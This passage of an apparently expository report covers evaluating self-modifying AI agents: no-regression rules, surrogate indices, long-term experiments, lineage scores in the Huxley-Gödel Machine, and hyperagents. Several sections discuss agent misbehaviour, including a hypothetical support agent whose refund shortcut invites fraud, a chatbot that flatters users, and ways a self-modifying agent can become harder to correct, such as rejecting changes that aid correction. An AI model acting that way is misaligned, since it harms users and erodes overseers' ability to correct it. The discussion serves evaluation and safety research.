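The same change can pass or fail a no-regression rule depending on how many protected cases the evaluator replays. If she picks two of the 700 at random, there is an 89% chance that neither is among the 40 lost cases and the change passes. If she picks 50, there is a 95% chance that at least one is and the change fails. Replaying more cases makes the rule stricter, whereas it makes an estimate of the net gain more precise. Weighing gains against losses is therefore the better rule for measuring net impact. It can also include a harm weight, and in this example the change remains beneficial as long as a lost case counts for less than 2.5 newly resolved ones.

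After the household agent's edit, 15.5% of paired runs with the same task and seed went from failure to success, and 11.9% went from success to failure. Some of these reversals were presumably due to chance, but a strict no-regression rule with enough protected cases would have rejected the edit even though it helped overall.

A company that weighs losses against gains can still keep fixed limits on serious violations, such as disclosing a customer's address. It could also limit the average loss within particular groups of tasks, so that a large gain for most customers does not hide a large loss for a few. Cai and colleagues outline this extension.

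A demanding test will also reject good changes. Cai and colleagues had agents propose 288 changes to a program that solves data-science problems, and only two passed validation on 48 tasks. When they ran the candidates three times each on other tasks, between 26% and 39% appeared to meet the target, depending on how the agents had generated them. Luck probably inflated those percentages, but further runs supported at least one rejected change. Its measured contribution in validation was 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower confidence bound was 0.038.

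This problem gets worse as an agent improves, because the remaining gains become smaller and harder to distinguish from noise. Cai and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of test runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one. This holds even for procedures that choose their tasks as they go and stop once they have enough evidence.

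### Effects outside the test

A test provides little information about behaviour that none of its tasks trigger. Suppose the new support agent handles 1,000 test cases without revealing a customer's address. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range), which would mean three disclosures a month at the company's usual volume. Ordinary tests can also miss many changes in behaviour. In research that Pu and colleagues cite, the existing tests for a small coding agent rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed its behaviour. A specially designed set rejected 59.9%, but raised false alarms on 4.0% of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged.

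Testing a change on more tasks does not help if the score leaves out the people affected. For example, the share of resolved cases does not count the false complaints that rival firms receive. A larger sample also does not correct for a grader that shares the agent's mistakes.

The company could run a live trial in which a random half of its customers deal with the new version. But customers talk to each other, so some in the other half may hear of the trick and send false complaints to the old version. The harm would then appear in both halves, and the difference between them would understate it. Assigning whole regions to one version or the other would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

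A one-month trial also ends long before the false complaints begin in month 7. Testing more customers in that month would measure the early gain more precisely but wouldn't reveal the later harm, which the company would have to predict from other evidence. The guarantees that Cai and colleagues prove have the same problem, because when users respond to an update, the evaluator needs a limit on the effect of that response before releasing the update. A trial that lasted past month 7 could detect the false complaints, but the company would be paying for them in the meantime. Including only a small share of customers could reduce that cost, though the trick might then take longer to spread.

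## Estimating effects that appear only later

A six-month trial of the support agent would find a gain of 360 cases and no harm, because the false complaints begin in month 7. Effects can come late for several reasons. Some build up slowly, like the wear on the runner's bones. Others depend on how people respond. Customers need time to notice the quick refunds, work out how to exploit them and tell their friends. A rare event can look like a late effect. If the changed agent reveals an address once in 5,000 cases and the company handles 1,000 cases a month, the first disclosure will take five months on average, although the risk was there from the first day. Some habits do harm only in conditions that have not yet arisen, such as a product recall that brings thousands of complaints in a week.

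The reason for the delay affects what an evaluator can find out early. A scan can show damage to a bone before it breaks, and customers may start asking about refunds before they start lying to get them. A recall gives no such warning, so the evaluator has to test the agent on made-up recall cases.

### Predicting a late outcome from early signs

A surrogate is a quantity that an evaluator observes early and uses to predict a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may use the size of a tumour to predict survival. It is not enough for the two to be correlated. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion:

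$$W \perp Y \mid S, X$$

*W* is whether a person received the treatment, *Y* is the late outcome, *S* is the surrogate and *X* is what the evaluator knew about the person beforehand. The formula means that *W* and *Y* are independent once *S* and *X* are known. If two patients have the same background and tumour size, knowing which of them took the drug must not help predict who will live longer. A drug that shrinks tumours but also damages the heart fails the criterion.

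A single surrogate seldom captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction of the late outcome. Their method uses two datasets. The trial shows who received the treatment and what early signs followed, but not the late outcome. The second dataset contains early signs and late outcomes for other people, and need not show whether they were treated. The calculation has three steps:

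1. In the second dataset, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early signs and people's backgrounds.
2. Use the model to predict the late outcome for everyone in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's.

The result equals the average effect on the late outcome if three assumptions hold. First, treatment in the trial must be random, or at least unrelated to people's prospects once the evaluator adjusts for their backgrounds. Second, the early signs together must meet Prentice's criterion. Third, people with the same early signs and background must have the same distribution of late outcomes in both datasets.

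Suppose the support agent's company belongs to a group with 40 other shops, and their records cover several years. Two early signs predict false complaints: questions about refunds from customers who have no complaint, and online posts about the shop's refunds. In the records, each extra question a month goes with later harm equal to 3 cases a month, and each extra post with harm equal to 5. In the third month of the trial, the changed agent's customers ask 20 more of these questions than the control group and write 2 more posts, after scaling both groups to 1,000 cases. The predicted harm is then

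$$3\times 20+5\times 2=70 \text{ cases a month}$$

The true figure is 90. The prediction is only 22% too low, but over months 7 to 24 it gives a harm of 1,260 instead of 1,620, which changes the 24-month total from −180 to +180. The error could come from customers who learn the trick from a friend and never ask or post anything about it. In that case, the change causes harm that neither early sign captures, so Prentice's criterion fails.

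### How accurate the surrogate index has been

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. The original trial in Riverside randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

To see whether they could have predicted this, Athey and colleagues set aside the late outcomes from Riverside and learned the link between early and late outcomes from 13,725 people in three other places. They also tried the simplest alternative, assuming that the average effect so far would continue.

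| Quarters of early data | Effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the nine-year result, while the average effect up to then was nearly double that result. The Riverside programme pushed people to take any job quickly, and its early advantage faded. The index accounted for this because people in the other places had also found work early and then lost it. The index's standard error was 0.6 points, half that of the nine-year estimate. But with only one quarter of data the index was far too low, and an evaluator at the time would not have known that six quarters were enough. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have worked in earlier trials, so that later evaluators do not have to guess.

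Because the late outcomes were available, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. Once they had six quarters of surrogates, knowing whether someone was in the programme barely improved the prediction of employment, as Prentice's criterion requires. But comparability failed, because employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere. A gap that is the same for everyone doesn't affect the estimate, since it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one group's average from the other's. The estimate does go wrong if early work predicts later work more strongly in one place than in another.

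The data barely narrow the range of possible effects if the evaluator does not make these assumptions. Without assuming Prentice's criterion, the six-quarter data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4 points.

*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also reported good results from a commercial test, in which estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of actual revenue once the first month had passed. In both tests, however, the early results were part of the late outcome, so the index had less left to predict. The first six quarters of employment, for example, make up a sixth of the nine-year average.

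A harder test produced larger errors. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied the index to nine randomized trials in poorer countries. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the outcomes came 5 to 20 years later. They fitted the prediction model to each trial's own control group, which should make comparability much less of a problem than usual. They measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's outcomes vary. The average effect in the trials was 0.105, and the index underestimated it by 0.05 to 0.07, or roughly half. Even for the best versions of the method, the typical error was about 0.10, almost as large as the average effect.

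Bernard and colleagues think the main reason is missing surrogates, meaning the programmes worked partly through things the early surveys did not measure. They suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's benefit. A lower bound on a late harm is much less reassuring, because an evaluator who relies on it will accept changes she should reject.

They also compared the index's estimates with the trials' and found an average slope of 0.3, so a true effect of 0.3 would appear as 0.09. They argue that noise in the trials' estimates can't explain the low slope, since the index's errors also grow with the size of the effect. But they calculated those errors by subtracting the same noisy estimates, which produces such a pattern by itself. The average shortfall is better evidence, because random noise tends to cancel in an average.

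The index can also err in the other direction. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes how this can happen when later investments follow promising early results. For instance, a shop might give its best new customers a discount in their second year, and the estimated effect of their early purchases would then include the effect of the discount. Hidden common causes can have a similar effect. People with more free time use a website more this month and next year, so a model will overestimate how much an extra visit now increases later use. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the method for cases like this. Researchers checked several ways of estimating long-term effects from ordinary records against a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora. The estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign (Sigerson,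 Cunningham and colleagues, *Evaluating for the Long Term*, 2026).

### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats and raised deaths

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from medicine. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. Doctors hoped that suppressing these beats would prevent sudden deaths, and several drugs suppressed them well. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs also saved lives.

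Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an entry in a database of clinical trials, describes a study that began enrolling patients at 27 centres in June 1987. Doctors first gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether any of them suppressed the patient's extra heartbeats. Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo without telling them or their doctors which. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying.

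The Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* reproduces the summary of the final results for these two drugs. The encainide part of the trial had 432 patients on the drug and 425 on placebo, and the flecainide part had 323 and 318. The summary combines the two parts when it gives deaths, after ten months on average:

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
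|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In all, 8.3% of patients on a drug died, compared with 3.5% on placebo. The largest increase was in deaths from irregular heartbeat, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when the investigators stopped that part early too because of excess deaths. Pratt and Moye, in *The cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*, call the early results especially surprising because these patients had been at only moderate risk.

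A simple equation shows how a treatment can improve a surrogate and worsen the outcome:

$$\text{effect on outcome}=m\,\Delta S+D$$

Here Δ*S* is the treatment's effect on the surrogate, *m* is how much the outcome changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and *D* is the treatment's effect on the outcome by other routes. Prentice's criterion requires *D* to be zero. In the heart trial, the drugs raised the death rate by 4.8 points overall, so *D* was a rise of 4.8 points if suppressing the extra beats saved nobody, and more if it saved some patients. The extra beats may have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case *m* was close to zero and suppressing them prevented few deaths.

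The final report did not explain what caused the extra deaths. Patients on the drugs had about as many non-fatal heart attacks as those on placebo, but 11 patients on the drugs died of shock after a new attack, compared with 3 on placebo. Perhaps the drugs made a new attack more dangerous.

Adding more surrogates might not have revealed the harm, which showed up only in the number of deaths. The two groups did not differ in fainting, heart failure, non-fatal episodes of rapid heartbeat or several other warning signs, so an index that combined these signs with the extra beats would probably have favoured the drugs.

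The surrogate can mislead even if *D* is zero for everyone. Suppose a website change leads loyal users to make 100 more visits a week and occasional users to make 20 fewer. Total visits rise by 80, but the loyal users would have stayed anyway, and some occasional users now leave for good. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that short-term use can rise this way while long-term retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

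### How often early results reverse

The heart trial is famous partly because it was a surprise, so it gives little idea of how common such reversals are. Online companies have more evidence, because the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year, showing different versions of a service to random groups of users. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a day-long workshop with 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought an effect seldom changes sign between the short and the long run, and that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make better stories. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

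The exceptions tend to involve the quality of what users see, aggressive ways of making money, and prices. Facebook removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications. The time they spent on the site fell at first, but a year later it was higher than in the control group. The refund habit resembles these exceptions more than a typical change to a website, because it gives customers something attractive now and affects how they behave later.

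This evidence is weaker for harmful changes than for useful ones. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies quickly end experiments that are going badly, so few long experiments involve a clear harm. Two months is also not very long, and the outcomes are mostly business measures, such as how many people use the service each day. A change could keep people using a service for years without making them any better off.

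The workshop also concluded that the early effect is often hard to beat as a predictor of the late one. It predicted badly in the job-training test, but the participants were mainly judging whether it leads to the right decision. In Riverside, the early effect had the right sign from the first quarter, and only its size was wrong. When an agent's change brings both a benefit and a harm, knowing the signs is not enough, because the net impact depends on which is larger.

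Sigerson and colleagues suggest that the same problem may exist for chatbots, where a company could change the language model or its standing instructions. A chatbot that flatters its users might well do better in a week-long test, because users enjoy flattery immediately and bad advice can take months to cause trouble. If so, this case would belong with the exceptions about quality, and the company would need to follow its users for much longer than a week.

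### Separating what users learn from what they see

When users adapt to a change, an evaluator can try to measure the adaptation directly. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how this was done for ads on Google's search pages. Showing more ads immediately brings in more clicks. But users who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore ads, which Hohnhold and colleagues call ads blindness, and good ads can have the opposite effect.

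Hohnhold and colleagues found that they could not measure what users had learned by showing one group the new system for several months, showing another group the old one, and tracking how the difference between them changed. The immediate effect of the new system varied with the season and with other updates, and even small variations could hide the effect of learning.

They solved this by adding a final period in which both groups get the same system. During the main period, one group sees system A and the other sees system B, which shows more ads. Afterwards both see A, so any difference in how often they click must come from what they learned earlier. They also make a similar comparison before the experiment to check that the groups were alike to begin with.

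This gives an answer only after the main period ends, which can take months. To follow the learning as it happens, Hohnhold and colleagues added another group that sees B for a single day. The software picks new members for this group every day from users who otherwise almost always see A. Each day, the long-term group and the one-day group both see B, but only the long-term group is used to it. The difference between them measures learning up to that day.

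In ten tests of different ad systems, users' willingness to click moved towards a new stable level, roughly along an exponential curve:

$$L(t)=L_\infty\left(1-e^{-at}\right)$$

*L*(*t*) is the learned change after *t* days, *L*<sub>∞</sub> is its final size, and *a* is the speed of learning, which was about the same in all ten tests. If *a* were 0.01 a day, about 59% of the change would happen in the first 90 days, so an evaluator could divide the learned change measured at 90 days by 0.59 to estimate its final size.

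The quality of the ads users had seen predicted fairly well how they would react to a new system, but reactions to changes in the look of the page were much harder to predict. Google used the results to give users' satisfaction more weight in deciding which ads to show. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. This is Google's account of its own success, but the finding is more believable because it went against the company's short-term interest in showing more ads. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used experiments to study how LinkedIn members' behaviour changed with the level of advertising.

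The support agent's company could copy the design. It would give one group of customers the changed agent for several months, then give everyone the old agent for a few weeks and compare how many false complaints each group sends. Any difference would be due to what customers had learned. But a curve fitted to the first half-year would be a poor guide to later effects. Each of Google's users learned from the ads they saw, so most of the change came early, whereas a trick that customers pass to one another may spread slowly for months and then spread quickly. Talk between customers would also shrink the difference between the groups, as in any live trial.

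### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old version while everyone else gets the new one. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that platforms use such groups to measure the combined effect of many changes over a long period. The researchers studied a holdout group at Facebook that had seen no ads in its newsfeed for nine years. They measured how much people valued access to Facebook, using an experiment that gave participants a real incentive to answer truthfully. Among 53,083 users, they found no significant difference in that value between those who saw ads and those who didn't. The study is valuable because it measures what the service is worth to its users, which click records can't show.

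A holdout requires the company to keep the old version working, and if the change is good, the holdout group goes without it. The new version also rarely stays the same, so the difference between the groups comes to reflect all its updates together. After two years, the support agent's company could no longer tell what the refund habit alone had done. It could still tell whether the agent's changes to itself since the start, taken together, had helped, including effects that came about through later self-changes.

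### Asking people to predict

An evaluator can also ask experts what they expect. This method requires the fewest resources, and unlike the others it can cover conditions that have not yet arisen. For example, anyone who has worked in a shop might have guessed that customers would exploit quick refunds.

*Forecasting Social Science* examined forecasts of research results in 100 projects posted on a prediction website between 2020 and 2024. The projects attracted 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results available. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but their average forecast predicted fairly well which effects would be large. Academics were only slightly more accurate than other forecasters. An evaluator would therefore do better to average many forecasts than to search for the best expert, and should probably lower that average somewhat.

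Much less is known about forecasts of effects years ahead. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed the record of long-range forecasting and found it hard to judge, because forecasters seldom stated how confident they were and there was usually no simple method to compare them with. Most forecasts also predict what the world will be like, not what difference an action will make. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* draws this distinction and proposes collecting the second kind for randomized trials whose long-run results would show who was right. Estimating net impact also requires the second kind, because net impact is relative to a baseline.

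### Choosing and combining methods

The methods differ in cost, in how soon they give an answer and in how they go wrong:

| Method | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the early effect continues | Very low | Days to months | Usually the right sign on online platforms; nearly twice too large in the job-training test |
| Surrogate index | Moderate, if suitable records exist | Months to about two years | Found roughly half the average effect in nine long trials |
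| Long holdout group | High | As long as the effects take | Chance, contact between groups and later updates |
| Expert forecasts | Low | Days to weeks | Effects too large on average; little evidence for distant ones |

An evaluator can't assume that the error in any row will hold in a new case. Sigerson and colleagues warn that a surrogate index for notifications may be useless for changes to search results, and a surrogate that works for one kind of self-modification may presumably be useless for another. They recommend running at least a few long experiments even if most decisions rely on surrogates, because there is no other way to check whether the surrogates work. The support agent's company could keep a small holdout for the agent's riskiest changes, such as those that give customers money, and use what it learns to judge similar changes sooner.

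An evaluator must also decide how much a rough estimate should change her mind. Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* argues that estimates of later effects are usually less precise, so they should move her less far from what she believed before. In the simplest case, the updated estimate is

$$\text{new estimate}=x_0+\frac{s_0^2}{s_0^2+s^2}\,(x-x_0)$$

Here *x*₀ is the effect she expected beforehand and *s*₀ is her uncertainty, while *x* is the measured effect and *s* is its standard error. Suppose the company expected no effect, with an uncertainty of 50 cases a month. It then measures the early gain as 60 with a standard error of 10, and predicts a late harm of 70 with a standard error of 70. The estimated gain falls only slightly, to 58, while the estimated harm falls to 24.

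The arithmetic is correct, but it can make a company too willing to accept changes with early benefits and late harms, because the result depends heavily on the starting assumption that late harm is zero on average. If past changes that gave away money had usually led to harm of about 50 cases a month, the company should start from 50, and the updated estimate would be 57. The less precisely an evaluator can measure a late effect, the more her estimate depends on her starting assumption, and for some effects no method can supply a well-supported one.

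## Effects passed on to later versions of the agent

A change can affect later versions of the agent by making it better or worse at improving itself, or by introducing flaws that they inherit. Net impact includes both effects, because the agent would also keep changing without the change, though probably in different ways.

Suppose the support agent changes itself at the start of every month, and each change adds 5 resolved cases a month from then on. For month 1 it has two options. One is a shortcut that resolves 10 more cases a month immediately. The other is to start keeping notes on failed cases. The notes resolve nothing by themselves, but they help the agent choose its later changes, so that each adds 8 cases instead of 5. Over 24 months the shortcut gains 240 cases. The notes gain 3 extra cases a month from each of the 23 later changes, the earliest of which lasts 23 months and the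 latest only one:

$$3\times(23+22+\dots+1)=3\times 276=828$$

The shortcut would do better in a one-month test. But the notes would be the better choice even if they added only one case to each later change, for a gain of 276. An evaluator who credits the notes with these extra cases should credit each later change with only 5 cases, or she will count the extra cases twice.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

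*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) found that the Darwin Gödel Machine's main assumption, that better coders are better self-modifiers, is often wrong. Some high-scoring agents had descendants that stagnated, while some weaker agents' descendants did much better. The paper's system therefore evaluates an agent by its "clade", meaning the agent and all later versions derived from it.

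The system starts with one coding agent and grows a family tree. At each step, it either has an agent produce a modified child or tests an agent on one more task. When the budget runs out, it returns a single agent, and only that agent's score matters. If the system can tell which agent is best, the clade metaproductivity of agent *a* is

$$\text{CMP}(a)=E\left[\max_{a'\in C(a)}U(a')\right]$$

*C*(*a*) is the lineage of *a* when the search ends, and *U* is the share of tasks an agent solves. *E* is the average over the ways the search might continue, so CMP is the expected score of the best agent in the lineage. It depends on the remaining budget, because an agent whose descendants improve slowly is worth little near the end of the search.

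CMP leaves out what a new agent teaches the system about other branches of the tree. Wang and colleagues define a broader measure that includes this, but consider it too hard to estimate. They estimate CMP by pooling all the tests that the lineage has taken so far:

$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{passes in the lineage}}{\text{passes in the lineage}+\text{failures in the lineage}}$$

In an invented example, agents A and B each have two descendants, and every agent takes ten tests.

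| | Own passes | Descendants' passes | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 and 2 | 11/30 ≈ 0.37 |
| B | 4 | 7 and 8 | 19/30 ≈ 0.63 |

A system that chooses agents by their own scores would build on A, while one that chooses by their lineages' scores would build on B. Pooling the scores in each lineage also makes the comparison less noisy. The two agents' own scores differ by less than one standard error, while their lineages' scores differ by about two.

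However, the estimate is an average, while CMP concerns the best agent. If agent C passes 4 tests and its descendants pass 1 and 9, its lineage scores only 14/30, or 0.47, even though the lineage contains the strongest agent of all. The system partly corrects for this by testing high-scoring agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. If C's best descendant takes 40 more tests and passes 36, the lineage score rises to 50/70, or 0.71.

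The search works as follows:

1. The system compares the number of agents with *N*<sup>0.6</sup>, where *N* is the number of tests so far. If there are no more agents than that, it creates a new one. Otherwise it runs another test. This allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.
2. To choose a parent, it draws a random score for each agent, based on the passes and failures in the agent's lineage, and picks the agent with the highest draw. The more tests a lineage has taken, the closer the draw usually is to its pass rate.
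3. To choose an agent to test, it does the same with each agent's own passes and failures.
4. At the end, it returns the agent with the highest cautious estimate of its own score, so that an agent with a few lucky passes is unlikely to win.

For a lineage with *s* passes and *f* failures, the random score comes from a beta distribution with parameters τ(1 + *s*) and τ(1 + *f*), where τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. As the search goes on, τ grows and the draws vary less. At the start, when τ is 1, B's draw would beat A's about 98% of the time. A's occasional wins are useful because its two poor descendants may have been bad luck.

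Testing one task at a time also lets the system drop an agent after a few failures. But the system runs many tests in parallel, and easy tasks finish sooner, so a new agent's early results skew toward easy tasks and make it look better than it is. Wang and colleagues saw little of this bias once an agent had taken more than 50 tests.

### What the theorem proves

The paper's theorem concerns a system that knows the true CMP of every agent. Such a system could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, under four assumptions:

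- only the final agent's score matters;
- an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before;
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget;
- each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

In this setting, the Gödel machine compares one parent with one child at a time and chooses which to build on. The final agent must come from the chosen agent's lineage, so the chosen agent's CMP equals the expected final score given that choice. Choosing the agent with the higher CMP is therefore optimal.

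The result nearly restates the problem, since anyone who knows how well each option will turn out can choose the best. It doesn't cover the pooled estimate, which is what the system uses. The first two assumptions also fail for the support agent, because the cases it resolves or loses along the way matter to the company, and the agent's results depend on what customers have learned from earlier refunds.

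A company with one live agent can't build a tree of alternative versions. The success-story algorithm, developed by Schmidhuber and his colleagues in the 1990s, suits this situation better. At each checkpoint, the agent undoes any series of self-modifications that did not lead to a higher long-term rate of reward. This method judges a change by everything that followed it, including later changes. However, it compares the agent only with its own past, so it would also credit the agent's modifications with gains from outside causes, such as the company's new web page.

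### How well lineage scores predict improvement

Wang and colleagues used finished searches to test whether lineage scores predict later success. They correlated the best score among each agent's descendants with the number the system had used to judge that agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always builds on its best agent so far, judged each agent by its own score. The new system used the lineage score. For this test, they excluded the agent's own tests and the branch containing the best descendant from the lineage score, because including them would have made the prediction partly circular.

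The weighted correlations give more influence to predictions based on more tests. The first two columns of figures cover 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| System | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

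An agent's own score only weakly predicted its descendants' performance in every case. The lineage score predicted it better, though only slightly so in the unweighted SWE-bench column. The two results are not fully comparable, because the lineage prediction leaves out a branch and so can be made only for agents with at least two tested branches.

In the main experiment, all three systems started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests.

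| System | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the new system beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. The reduction in computing time is much larger, but some of it comes from running steps in parallel and testing agents one task at a time. The experiment doesn't show how much the lineage score contributed.

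A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, raised the agent's score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Part of that gain may be specific to those tasks. On 207 new tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, the agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1%, while the leading human-designed agent scored 39.6% with the same language model, GPT-5-mini. With the stronger GPT-5, the evolved agent scored 47.8% and the human-designed agent 48.3%. The improvement therefore carried over to new tasks and a new model, though the gain on the new tasks was smaller than on the original ones.

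*U* measures only solved tasks, not harm. Suppose B's lineage also deleted a customer's records in 6 of its 30 tests, while A's lineage did nothing harmful. If each harmful test subtracts λ from the number of solved tasks, B's lineage scores (19 − 6λ)/30 and A's still scores 11/30, so B is the better choice only if λ is below about 1.33. An evaluator can pool harms across a lineage as easily as passes, provided the tests detect the harms.

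### Comparing two methods of improvement

A lineage score mixes up how good an agent is at its tasks with how good it is at improving. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, measure the second ability separately. A hyperagent is a program with a part that solves tasks and a part that rewrites the program, including the rewriting part itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, a fixed procedure decides what each agent should try to improve. To measure a rewriting part, the researchers freeze it, let it produce up to *k* new task-solving agents, and calculate

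$$\text{imp@}k=U(\text{best new agent})-U(\text{starting agent})$$

The best new agent is picked on one set of tasks, and *U* is measured on another. In the main test, hyperagents that had learned to judge research papers and design rewards for robots had to produce agents that grade solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. With *k* = 50, the original rewriting part achieved a median gain of 0.0 (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.13). The experienced hyperagents made large gains, nearly all due to their rewriting parts, which had acquired a lasting memory and a way of tracking performance, much like the support agent's notes.

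However, the starting agent scored zero on the mathematics task because its answers were in the wrong format. A rewriting part that had learned to fix formats elsewhere could therefore make a large gain without being much better at improving agents in general.

The researchers chose which hyperagents to transfer by their descendants' gains, discounted for each generation. They applied the discount because it is hard to credit an ancestor with a gain that came many changes later, not because they valued later benefits less.

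Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations for judging a revised method of improvement. The evaluator copies the agent's entire state, including its memory and tools. One copy continues with the old method and the other with the revised one, with the same tasks, permissions and budget. After the same number of changes to each, the evaluator compares them by a standard that neither can alter. Without this pairing, the revised method could look better only because it started from a better agent.

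With *K* starting versions and *n* further changes to each copy, the estimated effect is

$$D_n=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(J_{k,n}^{\text{revised}}-J_{k,n}^{\text{old}}\right)$$

where *J* is the score of the agent that each continuation produces. Suppose the company copies 10 versions of its support agent and lets every copy make five changes. The revised method ends up 12 cases a month ahead on average, but the differences vary with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error is 20/√10, or 6.3, so the advantage is slightly less than two standard errors. Testing the final agents on more cases would help little if most of the variation comes from which changes each copy happened to find. The company would need more pairs.

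Pu and colleagues would also report the resources used to develop the revised method separately. A method that finds better changes with the same resources may still not be worth developing if it takes a lot to develop and the agent will use it only a few times. The evaluator should also track harm in both continuations, including whether people can still stop and correct the agent. Five changes may be too few to judge a method, because it could find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, or do damage that appears only at the tenth change.

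### Losing the capacity to learn

A change can also raise today's score by removing something the agent needs to learn. Suppose the support agent already keeps notes on failed cases, then deletes the notes to answer faster. It resolves 15 more cases a month, or 360 over 24 months, but by the earlier figures it loses 828 cases because its later changes are less useful.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) builds on their 2025 paper, *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*. It describes three ways an agent can become harder to correct. The agent can lose the ability to represent what a correction is about, as when the support agent stops distinguishing a refund from a goodwill payment. It can give corrections less weight when it learns. It can also adopt an acceptance rule that rejects changes that would make it easier to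 correct. None of these requires the agent to want to resist correction, and its current work may show no sign of the problem.

Their formal argument concerns capacity, which is roughly how many different patterns a learner can fit. In learning theory, the gap between a learner's results on examples it has seen and on new ones is, in the worst case, roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

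where *d* is the capacity and *m* is the number of examples. If an agent's changes quadruple its capacity, people need about four times as many corrections to get the same guarantee. With too few, the agent can treat each correction as an exception and behave as before everywhere else. The guarantee survives self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model that the agent could turn itself into.

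This is a worst-case result. Large neural networks often handle new examples well even when their capacity far exceeds the number of training examples, so growing capacity is at most a warning sign.

The paper's own experiment adds little support. It compares a small classifier that stops training at a set point with one that trains longer. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 0.917 and 0.915, but the same corrections improved the first by 0.0050 and the second by 0.0044. That difference is much smaller than the variation the paper reports for either figure, and neither classifier modified itself. Dohare and colleagues provided better evidence in *Nature* in 2024, showing that neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn when they train on one task after another.

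An evaluator can test for this loss by giving the old and new versions of the support agent the same 20 corrections about a new returns policy, then testing both on 200 other returns. If the new version improves only on cases that closely match the corrections, it has become harder to teach. Wang, Dorchen and Jin propose keeping a change only if it doesn't lower performance and leaves the agent's response to such corrections above a minimum. The agent must not be able to alter this rule, or it could remove the second condition whenever that condition blocked a gain.

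### Flaws that later versions inherit

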